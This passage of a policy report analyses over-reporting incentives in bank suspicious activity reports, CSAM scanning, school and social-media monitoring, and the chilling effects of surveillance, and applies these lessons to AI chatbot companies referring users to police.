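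It is much harder to say how many reports help the police, partly because each source defines "use" differently. The Bank Policy Institute asked how often law enforcement contacted the bank with follow-up questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted how often agencies opened or downloaded reports, but GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) gives the share opened or downloaded only for CTRs, not for SARs. FinCEN publishes figures from Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators, who start with their cases and check whether a report existed.

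| Source | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute, 2017 data | Police contact the bank about a SAR | Median of 4% of SARs, at banks that keep track |
| GAO, fiscal years 2014–2023 | An agency opens or downloads a CTR through FinCEN's portal | 5.4% of CTRs |
| FinCEN, fiscal year 2025 | An IRS criminal investigation begins with a SAR, CTR or similar report | 11.7% of investigations |
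| FinCEN, fiscal year 2025 | At least one such report exists on the main subject of an IRS criminal investigation | 88.6% of investigations |

The bank survey probably understates use, because an investigator who finds what she needs in a SAR has no reason to call the bank. GAO's measure can overstate use, because an agency can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. It can also understate use, because the portal doesn't count views of the summary screen, where an investigator can read the key details. The 88.6 percent figure probably overstates use, because a suspect who runs a cash business may have CTRs on file that contributed nothing to the case.

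Bank reports can appear in many investigations even if very few of them lead to one. In 2025, 15.1 percent of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations and 47.6 percent of its active organized drug crime investigations had links to SARs or CTRs. Yet subjects of investigation in the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists appeared in only about 20,100 SARs, equivalent to 0.4 percent of the 4.8 million filed in a year. Other agencies would add to that number, but probably not enough to account for most SARs.

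No official figure covers all SARs. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on their use of the reports or the effect on their cases. Police may have lacked the time to investigate some reports, so a low rate of follow-up would not show that the customers in those reports were innocent.

### Why a bank might report too much

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), Előd Takáts, an economist then at Princeton University, explained how penalties could make bank reports less useful. In his model, a bank faces a fine for missing a money launderer but not for reporting an honest customer.

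In the model, a transaction has a small probability, α, of being money laundering. The bank can monitor it at a cost, m, and then gets a high or low signal that is correct with probability δ. It can then file a report at a cost, c. The government sees whether the bank filed but not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how thoroughly to investigate. It imposes a fine, F, if it proves laundering that the bank didn't monitor or didn't report.

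Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90 percent of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and for 990 of the 9,900 legal ones. If it reports only those, it files 1,080 reports, of which 8.3 percent are correct. The other 10 laundering transactions are among the 8,920 with a low signal, so a transaction with a low signal has about a 0.11 percent chance of being laundering.

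The bank then has to decide whether to report the low-signal transactions as well. Let β₀ be the chance that one of them is laundering, and I₀ the chance that the government would uncover it without a report. Filing is cheaper than staying silent if:

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

If a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 5 percent of unreported laundering, the bank will report every transaction once the fine exceeds about $1.8 million. The government is then no better informed than if the bank had reported nothing. If it has time to investigate 1,080 cases and picks them at random from the 10,000 reports, it will catch about 11 launderers, whereas it could have caught 90 when the bank was selective.

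A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, the bank in this example won't bother to monitor unless the fine exceeds about $46,000. Fines between $46,000 and $1.8 million produce selective reports. But that range exists only if filing a report is expensive enough compared with monitoring:

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

If filing a report costs $100, a fine can make the bank both monitor its customers and report selectively as long as monitoring costs no more than $792. If filing cost only $1, that limit would fall to $7.92, below the $10 that monitoring costs, and no fine would achieve both. Technology that makes filing cheaper can therefore make reports less useful.

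In Takáts's model, very high fines are worse than no fines, because the government learns nothing in either case, but with high fines the bank also pays for useless monitoring and paperwork. The right fine is also lower for more harmful crimes, because governments investigate those more thoroughly and are already more likely to discover a case the bank missed. Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks consider how each extra report makes the others less informative, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

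The most extreme result depends on the assumption that the government can't tell a strong report from a weak one. Real suspicious activity reports include a written account of the suspicion, so an investigator can often see that a bank filed only to protect itself, but someone still has to read the report to find that out.

### Do banks really cry wolf?

American data from the early years of SARs fit the theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to file them rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year on average between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious offense peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN warned that institutions seemed to be filing reports to avoid scrutiny, whether or not they had found anything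 suspicious.

Takáts had only a few years of data, though, and the attacks of September 2001 changed much else about law enforcement. Investigators may have been looking for terrorists instead of launderers, and prosecutors may have preferred to charge the underlying drug crime or fraud. The theory also depends on the amount of laundering having stayed roughly constant, which is hard to establish because launderers try to hide it.

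The evidence is better that banks had a reason to file too much. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, which put the large banks' case to the Senate in 2018, Baer said examiners judged banks by measures such as the number of alerts and SARs, not by whether the reports caught anyone. That is an interested party's complaint, but investigators have described similar results. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a former IRS investigator writes that many reports described unusual but lawful conduct and left out the context the police needed.

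However, the surveyed banks dismissed the great majority of their alerts rather than reporting them. More pressure also doesn't always produce worse reports. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This fits the model, in which pressure helps until it goes too far, but contradicts the claim that pressure only produces low-quality reports.

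The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that American bank reports have become less valuable for four years in a row because they start a shrinking share of IRS criminal investigations. It attributes the latest figure, 11.7 percent, to SARs alone, but that FinCEN figure covers all reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, and SARs started about 10 percent of investigations. The falling share could mean that the reports are getting worse or that the IRS is finding more cases in other ways.

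Investigators' more fundamental reply is that a report can be valuable even if nobody reads it when it arrives. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of the data in fiscal year 2025. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can search for old reports that reveal another bank account or a business partner. Analysts can also examine many reports together, as FinCEN did with 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling. If police use the reports this way, an excess of them does much less damage than the model predicts, because police search by name and don't have to read them all.

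GAO's data on cash reports support this argument only in part. Agencies opened 5.7 percent of CTRs within three years of filing, and 7.6 percent of the oldest group, from 2014, within nine years. Some reports do become useful later, but more than nine in ten of the oldest had still not been opened through the portal. SARs may stay useful for longer, since they contain an explanation as well as a transaction, but GAO published no comparable figures for them.

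Defending unread reports as an archive also changes the reason for collecting them. A bank reports the restaurant owner because it suspects her of something now. If the report is kept mainly because she might become a suspect in 2034, the government could make the same argument for keeping records on any customer.

### What it costs the customers

The restaurant owner may first notice a problem when the bank closes her account. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) points out that a bank can file a SAR without touching the account. But an opinion piece, American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, describes filing as formally acknowledging that the customer is a higher risk. A bank that keeps her must keep monitoring her and may look negligent if she turns out to be a criminal. If her account is small, keeping it may cost the bank more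 than the account earns.

Banks that restrict or close accounts usually tell customers very little, although the secrecy rule lets them say more. According to the joint statement of September 2026, they may tell a customer that a closure might be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. They may also discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions, as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists. If the bank told the restaurant owner that it was concerned about her cash deposits, she could bring in her receipts. If its letter says only that it has decided to end the relationship, she doesn't know what she needs to explain.

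She has even less chance of correcting the report itself. She can't dispute a document if she doesn't know it exists, and the bank's immunity generally prevents her from suing over it. If the police investigate and clear her, the bank might never find out. 464 agencies can look her up with FinCEN's search tool. In February 2026, the Treasury's inspector general found several deficiencies in how FinCEN managed agencies' access to the data, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026).

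Some groups are more likely to be reported because their ordinary behavior resembles a warning sign. Money services businesses, such as those that send cash abroad, filed about 97 percent of the human smuggling reports. In 59 percent of those, one reason the business gave was that it couldn't verify the sender's relationship to the recipient, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. Transfers along known migration routes were another common indicator. A Honduran roofer in Texas who is supporting his late brother's children sends money in the same way as a smuggler's client. FinCEN's analysis doesn't show how many of the people reported were involved in smuggling.

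Banks file SARs on cannabis businesses even when nothing seems wrong. About 80 percent of these reports record only that a transaction involved a cannabis business, and about 13 percent record that the bank ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Muslim customers and charities that work in war zones have also complained for years about losing accounts, but there are no general figures on closures by religion or ethnicity to check their complaints against.

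### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have begun to reduce the pressure on banks to file SARs. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators said that transactions close to the $10,000 limit do not by themselves require a SAR. They also said that banks do not have to separately review a customer after reporting them, or document a decision not to report.

Takáts wanted banks to pay a fee for each report, but in practice record-keeping had acted somewhat like a fee on not reporting, because banks spent staff time justifying each decision not to file. A Treasury undersecretary had acknowledged the industry's complaint that the records required were "increasingly onerous", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

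In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN accepts that banks can't detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Banks would have less reason to file weak reports just in case, so the proposal comes close to the protection from fines that Takáts recommended.

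The rules were still proposals on October 26, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* notes that they would leave the requirements for SARs unchanged. Penalties can also still be large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025 and fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026.

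If regulators had doubled the dollar thresholds for reporting in 2018, banks would have filed 65 percent fewer currency transaction reports but only 21 percent fewer suspicious activity reports, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO published in 2020.

Customers have gained less. Regulators clarified what banks may tell them, and in April and June 2026 adopted rules that stop three federal agencies from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, protected speech or, in some cases, lawful but unpopular business. The rules apply only to the agencies, so banks can still close accounts on their own initiative. None of the changes lets a customer see or contest a SAR.

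### How far does the comparison with chatbots go?

| | Banks | Chatbot companies |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Payments and account records | Private conversations, including fiction, fears and confessions |
| What they know about the person | A verified name, an address and often a source of income | Often no verified name |
| When US federal law requires a report | At least $5,000 and a reason to suspect a crime | Never, for threats of violence |
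| Risk if they stay silent | Fines from regulators | Lawsuits from victims and their families |
| Risk if they report an innocent person | Very little, because of legal immunity | Unclear |
| What they may tell the person | The suspicious facts, but not that a report exists | Generally whatever they choose |

Takáts's warning about incentives applies most directly. Damages for failing to report a killer can affect a chatbot company the way a fine for missing a launderer affects a bank, and once a reviewer has read a conversation, forwarding it to the police takes the company little effort. Under these conditions, the model predicts that penalties will fail to produce selective reports. Chatbot companies still have some reason to avoid reporting harmless people, but a law that gave them the immunity banks have while penalizing failure to report would remove much of that reason.

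Police can still keep up with OpenAI's roughly 800 violence-related referrals a year. Overload would become a serious problem if a reporting law raised that number to hundreds of thousands. It might also be worse than in banking, because a SAR can wait in a database, but someone must respond to a threat of violence before it can be carried out.

AI companies would find it harder than banks do to dismiss false alerts. A bank analyst can compare the restaurant's deposits with its sales and ask the owner for an invoice. A chatbot reviewer has no equivalent record of what a user intends, and may not know who the user is. The banks' dollar threshold excludes small transactions, but a conversation has no dollar amount. The rest of their standard, a "reason to suspect," is about as vague as anything the AI companies use.

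The argument for an archive is also weaker for conversations than for bank records. A bank transfer from 2026 may still reveal a connection in 2034 that nobody noticed at the time, but a violent sentence that someone typed after a divorce may be irrelevant eight years later. Old reports would sometimes help, for instance if a neighbor complained about someone whom OpenAI had reported the previous summer. But a searchable archive of people's worst thoughts would be far more intrusive than one of their cash deposits, and most of the people in it would probably be harmless.

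The banking rules offer a useful compromise on secrecy. A bank can tell a customer which transactions worried it without revealing whether it filed a report. An AI company could likewise tell a banned user which conversation led to the ban without saying whether it had called the police. The user could then explain, for example, that the conversation was a scene from a novel. If an attack may be imminent, the company could wait to tell the user until the police have acted.

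GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies had measures of how useful the reports were but did not share them consistently with the institutions that filed them. A bank or an AI company that never learns which of its reports were useful can't get much better at choosing what to report. OpenAI and the police could start recording the outcome of each referral far more easily now, at 800 a year, than after the number had grown to anything like 4.8 million.

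## What does the scanning of messages and images show?

Online platforms have spent years scanning what people write, store and send. Most of that experience is with child sexual abuse material, and companies have sent millions of reports of it to the CyberTipline. Schools and social networks have also used software to search ordinary writing for signs of suicide or violence, which is closer to what AI companies do.

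### Known images and new ones

Companies find most child sexual abuse material by hash matching, which compares files against lists on which every file has already been judged by people. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they share its hash with companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025. For images that are not on a list, companies use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to be illegal based on content such as nudity and a person's apparent age.

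Hash matching and classifiers fail in different ways. An exact hash match almost never misidentifies a file, but anyone can evade it by changing a single pixel. Many companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. The company must choose how similar two hashes have to be to count as a match, and a loose limit will also catch unrelated pictures. A classifier can misjudge what a picture shows, flagging a bath-time photo or a picture of a young-looking adult because it shares some features with illegal pictures.

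Classifiers can still be worth the extra errors because they can find new pictures, which may show a child whom somebody is abusing now. A hash match often leads to a person who is sharing an old picture of a victim whom the police found long ago. One child's images have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

Hash matching can also produce mostly false positives. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web for known abuse images before training AI models on them, and its system reported 1,098,047 possible matches to NCMEC. Amazon disclosed that people later checked these and confirmed 4,376, while the other 99.60 percent were false positives. If the company scanned at least 2 billion files, the system wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800 of them. But abuse images were so rare among the files that false matches still far outnumbered real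 ones, as they would in a search for violent users.

Amazon had accepted this risk to avoid missing anything. According to Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, a spokesperson called the company's matching threshold "over-inclusive." The reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC couldn't check them. Because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI," the press spent months describing a flood of AI-generated abuse images, although none of the images Amazon reported were AI-generated. In April, Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had retracted the 1,093,671 false reports.

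No user lost an account over these mistakes, because the files came from public websites. On Amazon Photos, where a match involves a customer, employees verify it. Amazon reported 21,437 images from 3,069 Photos accounts in 2025.

### How much do AI companies report?

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and companies sent all but about 170,000 of them. Amazon's false matches made up about 5 percent of the total.

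OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier. The number of users involved is probably lower, since OpenAI may file several reports about the same person or file. If the CyberTipline was still receiving reports at its 2025 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about 1.3 percent of them.

Anthropic breaks down its 15,079 reports by method. Hash matching produced most of them, its classifier for new material produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or immediate danger to a child. So at least 13 percent came from the classifier, which is more likely than hash matching to mistake an innocent picture for an illegal one. Neither company publishes how many of its reports proved to be wrong.

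OpenAI sent the CyberTipline an average of about 63,000 reports a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of violence-related referrals it made in the third quarter. The difference is partly because US law requires companies to report abuse material but not threats, and partly because companies can't find threats by hash matching.

Many reports involving AI are of little use to investigators. NCMEC received about 330,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, not counting Amazon's. More than 133,000 of those reports lacked enough information to show how anyone had used the technology, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Companies also often fail to say whether an image is real. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

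More than half of the reports from 12 companies in 2025 lacked the information needed to work out where the offense had occurred. The 12 included Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and Elon Musk's xAI. NCMEC says xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

### Why police struggle to sort the reports

A detective on one of the 61 American task forces that handle these reports may be responsible for 2,000 a year, or about eight every working day. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, describe a morning when a detective might have two reports, each about a person who posted one decades-old image. Such reports usually lead nowhere, but occasionally the person is abusing a child and has slipped up once. The detective can't tell from the reports which of the two to investigate.

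The scenario comes from *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a larger study from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but the bigger problem was that important and unimportant reports looked alike. One report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his son for abuse, while other reports that looked urgent came to nothing.

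Memes waste a lot of police time. Some widely forwarded jokes include a picture of a naked child and are technically illegal, so companies have to report them. The reporting form has a box for suspected memes, but many companies don't tick it. If no employee has viewed the file, the *Wilson* ruling may require a detective to get a warrant before opening it. She may then spend hours on paperwork for a meme she has already seen many times.

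Companies have little reason to spare her this work. An employee at a platform that was new to reporting told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and then asked whether that was right. NCMEC is reluctant to give companies written advice because the courts might then treat the companies as agents of the government.

An estimated 5 to 7.6 percent of American reports lead to an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8 percent of his state's reports in 2022 led to a child's rescue or to contact with a child being blackmailed over sexual images. These figures do not mean that the other reports were mistaken, since the police never fully investigate many of them. There are so many reports that even a few percent represents a lot of children. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the people interviewed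 considered the system enormously valuable.

Some of the problems have since eased. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so evidence is less likely to be deleted before the police get to it. An industry group also published a free guide to filing useful reports (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*). The share of reports that NCMEC classed as "informational," because they contained too little detail or concerned a viral image, fell from about 50 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2024. Better reports were not the only reason for the drop, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*.

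The REPORT Act extended compulsory reporting to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC sees this as a more realistic picture of how many children are trafficked online. That may be true, but companies facing large fines would also file more weak reports, and the total doesn't distinguish between the two effects. Report quality was still a concern in April 2026, when Senator Charles Grassley wrote to several companies about missing data. Eight companies had filed 81 percent of all reports, according to The Washington Times (2026).

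Unlike American agencies, German police publish how many of the reports they receive are relevant under criminal law. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the police, the interior ministry and the government's commissioner on child abuse. The other 48 percent, nearly 100,000 reports, concerned conduct that was not a crime in Germany. Some of those may have been accurate reports of images that American law covers and German law doesn't, so 48 percent is not the error rate of the companies' software.

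The BKA's president said it passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can combine many reports, so more than 16,000 of the relevant reports may have been useful. The number of relevant reports had risen from 89,336 in 2023, according to a Bundestag paper.

These reports continued after the expiry of the EU law that had allowed companies to voluntarily scan private messages. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported that German police were still receiving more than 10,000 a month in June. Companies had never needed that law to scan public posts or stored files.

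### The father and the medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. The father's phone copied the photographs to his Google account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

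Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and, because Google was also his phone company, his number. He appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. It had also reported him to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. He concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December.

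Mark appealed to Google again, offering the police report as evidence, but the company kept his account closed. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had found an older video of the child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video probably showed a private family moment with his wife. The police had access to all of this material and found no crime.

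Mark had just taken these photographs, so no hash list could have contained them. A classifier flagged them, and the human reviewer, who could see the child but not the nurse's request, did not correct the mistake. To clear him, Google might have had to read his messages or ask him for medical records. Either would have intruded further on his privacy, but less than the police search that followed.

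The police had no way to make Google correct its decision after they cleared Mark. The false positive also appeared in public statistics as a success. Hill found that Mark's son was among the more than 4,260 potential new child victims whom the CyberTipline said it had brought to the authorities' attention in 2021.

Even so, judging an image is easier than judging what someone intends to do. Possessing certain pictures is itself a crime, so an investigator who opens the file is usually looking at the alleged offense. Context matters in cases like Mark's, but it concerns past events that a doctor can confirm. A violent message is often only evidence of what its author might do later, which a closer reading can't settle and the author may not know.

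### Software that reads students' writing

American schools have been trying to judge intentions from writing for years. About 1,500 school districts use software from a company called Gaggle to monitor the searches, emails and documents of around 6 million students on school accounts and devices. An algorithm looks for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think the problem might be serious, they alert the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. If nobody at the school answers, they occasionally call the police. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes this process, which is very similar to OpenAI's.

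Many false alarms remain even after Gaggle's review. In Lawrence, Kansas, the company alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents over 10 months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms over homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health." Lurye (2025) obtained the figures for *Schools are using AI to spy on students* through a public records request, because companies like Gaggle do not publish their false alarm rates.

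A third of Gaggle's alerts are real, but the share could be much lower for violence alone. A third would be an excellent result if Gaggle looked only for planned killings, but it also looks for sadness, drug use and bullying, which are far more common among teenagers. An alert counts as real if it concerns any problem worth a school's attention.

Unlike AI companies, schools know who the student is, can call a parent, and can have a counselor talk to the student the same day. In Vancouver, Washington, alerts in one year concerned about 2,200 students, a tenth of the district's enrollment. One was a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. She described being called into the principal's office as "a bit much," but a mistake that goes no further does little damage.

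The damage is greater when the police are involved. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her in a school chat about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would "kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched the girl and she spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation, Lurye reported.

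Her mother blamed software that picks out words without looking at context. That explains why the message was flagged but not why she was arrested, since adults could have read the rest of the chat before they locked her up. Tennessee had also just passed a law requiring anyone who learned of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment."

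Alerts have led to involuntary hospitalizations as well as arrests. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities order a mental health examination for someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. Some of those children may be alive because of it, but others may have been in no danger, and the county's total does not separate the two groups. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

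Schools do have evidence that the software helps. Officials in Lawrence said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counselor in Vancouver said families often didn't know their child was struggling until the school called, and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages for Gaggle to pick up, knowing that a staff member would read them.

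These accounts are credible evidence that alerts can reach children who need help. They are weaker evidence of how many lives the software has saved, because the schools can't know what would have happened without it, and school officials told Bryan and Lurye that they do not track how well it works. A 2023 study by the research organization RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the study, pointed out that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counselors to respond. Vancouver was paying $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counselor.

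The monitoring also creates a collection of students' most private writing. When reporters asked Vancouver for records about the software, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents with no password protection, including poems, accounts of eating disorders and role-play with AI chatbots. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, and the screenshots may have outed them to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. Even a correct alert can cause this harm, because a student can be both suicidal and afraid of what their parents will learn.

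### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook tried a similar system on adults. In 2017, it began using a classifier to look for posts and live videos in which someone seemed to be considering suicide. The classifier also took into account friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?" Reviewers then decided whether to show the person sources of help or, in urgent cases, contact emergency services. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide over the previous year.

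That is nearly 10 visits a day, but Facebook did not say how many of the 3,500 people were in danger, or how many would have received help anyway from friends who saw the same post. Natasha Singer of The New York Times examined several police reports that followed Facebook's calls. In one, a woman in Ohio told an officer that she was not thinking of killing herself. He believed she might harm herself, told her she had to go to a hospital either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation.

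The officer may have been right, since people in crisis sometimes deny it. But after Facebook's alert, her denial was not enough to end the visit. OpenAI's policy of not calling the police about self-harm avoids this problem, but someone may die whom a police visit would have saved.

Facebook could also use comments from friends, who know whether the author of a post always jokes like that. Their alarm gives a classifier evidence beyond the words of the post. Chatbot companies lack this evidence because nobody who knows the user is there to react in a private conversation with ChatGPT.

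### What appeals reveal about moderation

Social media companies make millions of ordinary decisions about nudity, insults and scams, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest to publish how often they reverse them. A user can first complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, or 39.1 percent, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The rate was 46.2 percent at TikTok and 9.6 percent at YouTube.

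The people who appeal are not a random sample, so these figures don't show that platforms get two decisions in five wrong, or that YouTube is far more accurate than TikTok. For example, two platforms might each remove 1 million posts. The first makes 10,000 mistakes, and half of the wronged users appeal. The second makes 200,000 mistakes, but its appeal form is so hard to find that only 5,000 of the wronged users appeal. If 5,000 users who did break the rules also appeal on each platform, and both platforms judge every appeal correctly, both will reverse 50 percent of the decisions appealed, even though the second made 20 times as many mistakes.

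Independent review removes one source of bias, since the company no longer judges its own work. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, TikTok and several other platforms, disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could review the content. But the figures in its *Transparency Report* show that most of those cases were not about wrongful removals.

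| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed with the content | Appeals Centre Europe disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left up harmful content | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Suspensions are the closest equivalent to an AI company's bans, and the platforms did best on them. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the sample is tiny because the platforms seldom gave it the content it needed. When a platform does not hand over the content, the user can win by default, and such defaults made up 72 percent of all the centre's decisions. The platforms may have been more willing to supply the content when they expected to win, which would make the 35 percent figure too low, but nobody outside the platforms can check.

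Maynard found that independent bodies decided 85.5 percent of disputes against the platforms in the second half of 2025, but defaults probably explain much of that figure too. Appeals Centre Europe's own rate would be 88 percent if it counted defaults as disagreements, but a default doesn't show whether the original decision was right. The bodies' decisions also don't bind the platforms, so a user who wins may still not get an account back.

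Appeals Centre Europe's cases about violence and crime are the most relevant to chatbots, because they often depend on what someone meant. The centre disagreed with the platform in 12 of the 20 cases about content that had been removed, and in 138 of the 183 about content that had been left up. Selection inflates both figures, and 20 cases are very few, but the platforms had evidently removed some content wrongly and left some up wrongly under the same rules.

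## Do lawful users hold back when they may be watched?

Some lawful users probably do hold back, but the evidence is much better for web searches and Wikipedia than for chatbots. A company's counts of flags, bans or appeals don't include people who decide not to ask a question, so researchers have had to look for chilling effects indirectly.

### Why someone might drop a question

Suppose a nurse wants to ask ChatGPT how much insulin it takes to kill someone, because a patient's death has been bothering her. Let V be what the answer is worth to her, q the chance she sees of getting into trouble for asking, and L what that trouble would cost her. She will drop the question if:

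q × L > V

Her estimate of the risk of a police visit may be far from the real one. If ChatGPT has 1 billion users, OpenAI's roughly 800 violence-related referrals a year amount to fewer than one for every million users. If she would pay $10,000 to avoid a police visit, avoiding a risk that small is worth less than a cent to her. But if she has just read about an arrest and guesses that one such question in 1,000 leads to a visit, avoiding the risk is worth $10 to her, and she may well decide not to ask.

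The nurse may also fear something milder than the police. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compares two accounts of what holds people back. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer stressed uncertainty about the law and the fear of punishment. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove added the fear of embarrassment, exposure or being labeled a deviant. Both accounts could apply to chatbot users. The nurse doesn't know what triggers a flag, because the companies keep their thresholds secret, and she may dislike a stranger reading her question even if she is sure nothing else will happen.

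V depends on what else she can do. If a pharmacology textbook has the answer, she loses a few minutes by not asking. If she suspects that a colleague is killing patients, the answer may be worth far more to the patients than to her, but she decides based only on its value to her.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. PRISM had been running for years, so the news changed what people knew about surveillance much more than the surveillance itself.

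Penney studied whether the disclosures changed what people read on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack," and added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. The monthly average fell 19 percent, from about 2.78 million views before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

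A simple average ignores any trend that was already under way, so he also fitted a line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the disclosures. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures the sudden change in views and β₃ measures the change in monthly growth. Penney excluded the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its views. For the other 47 articles, β₂ was a drop of 693,617 views, about 24 percent of the total for May. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and then fell by about 26,000 a month.

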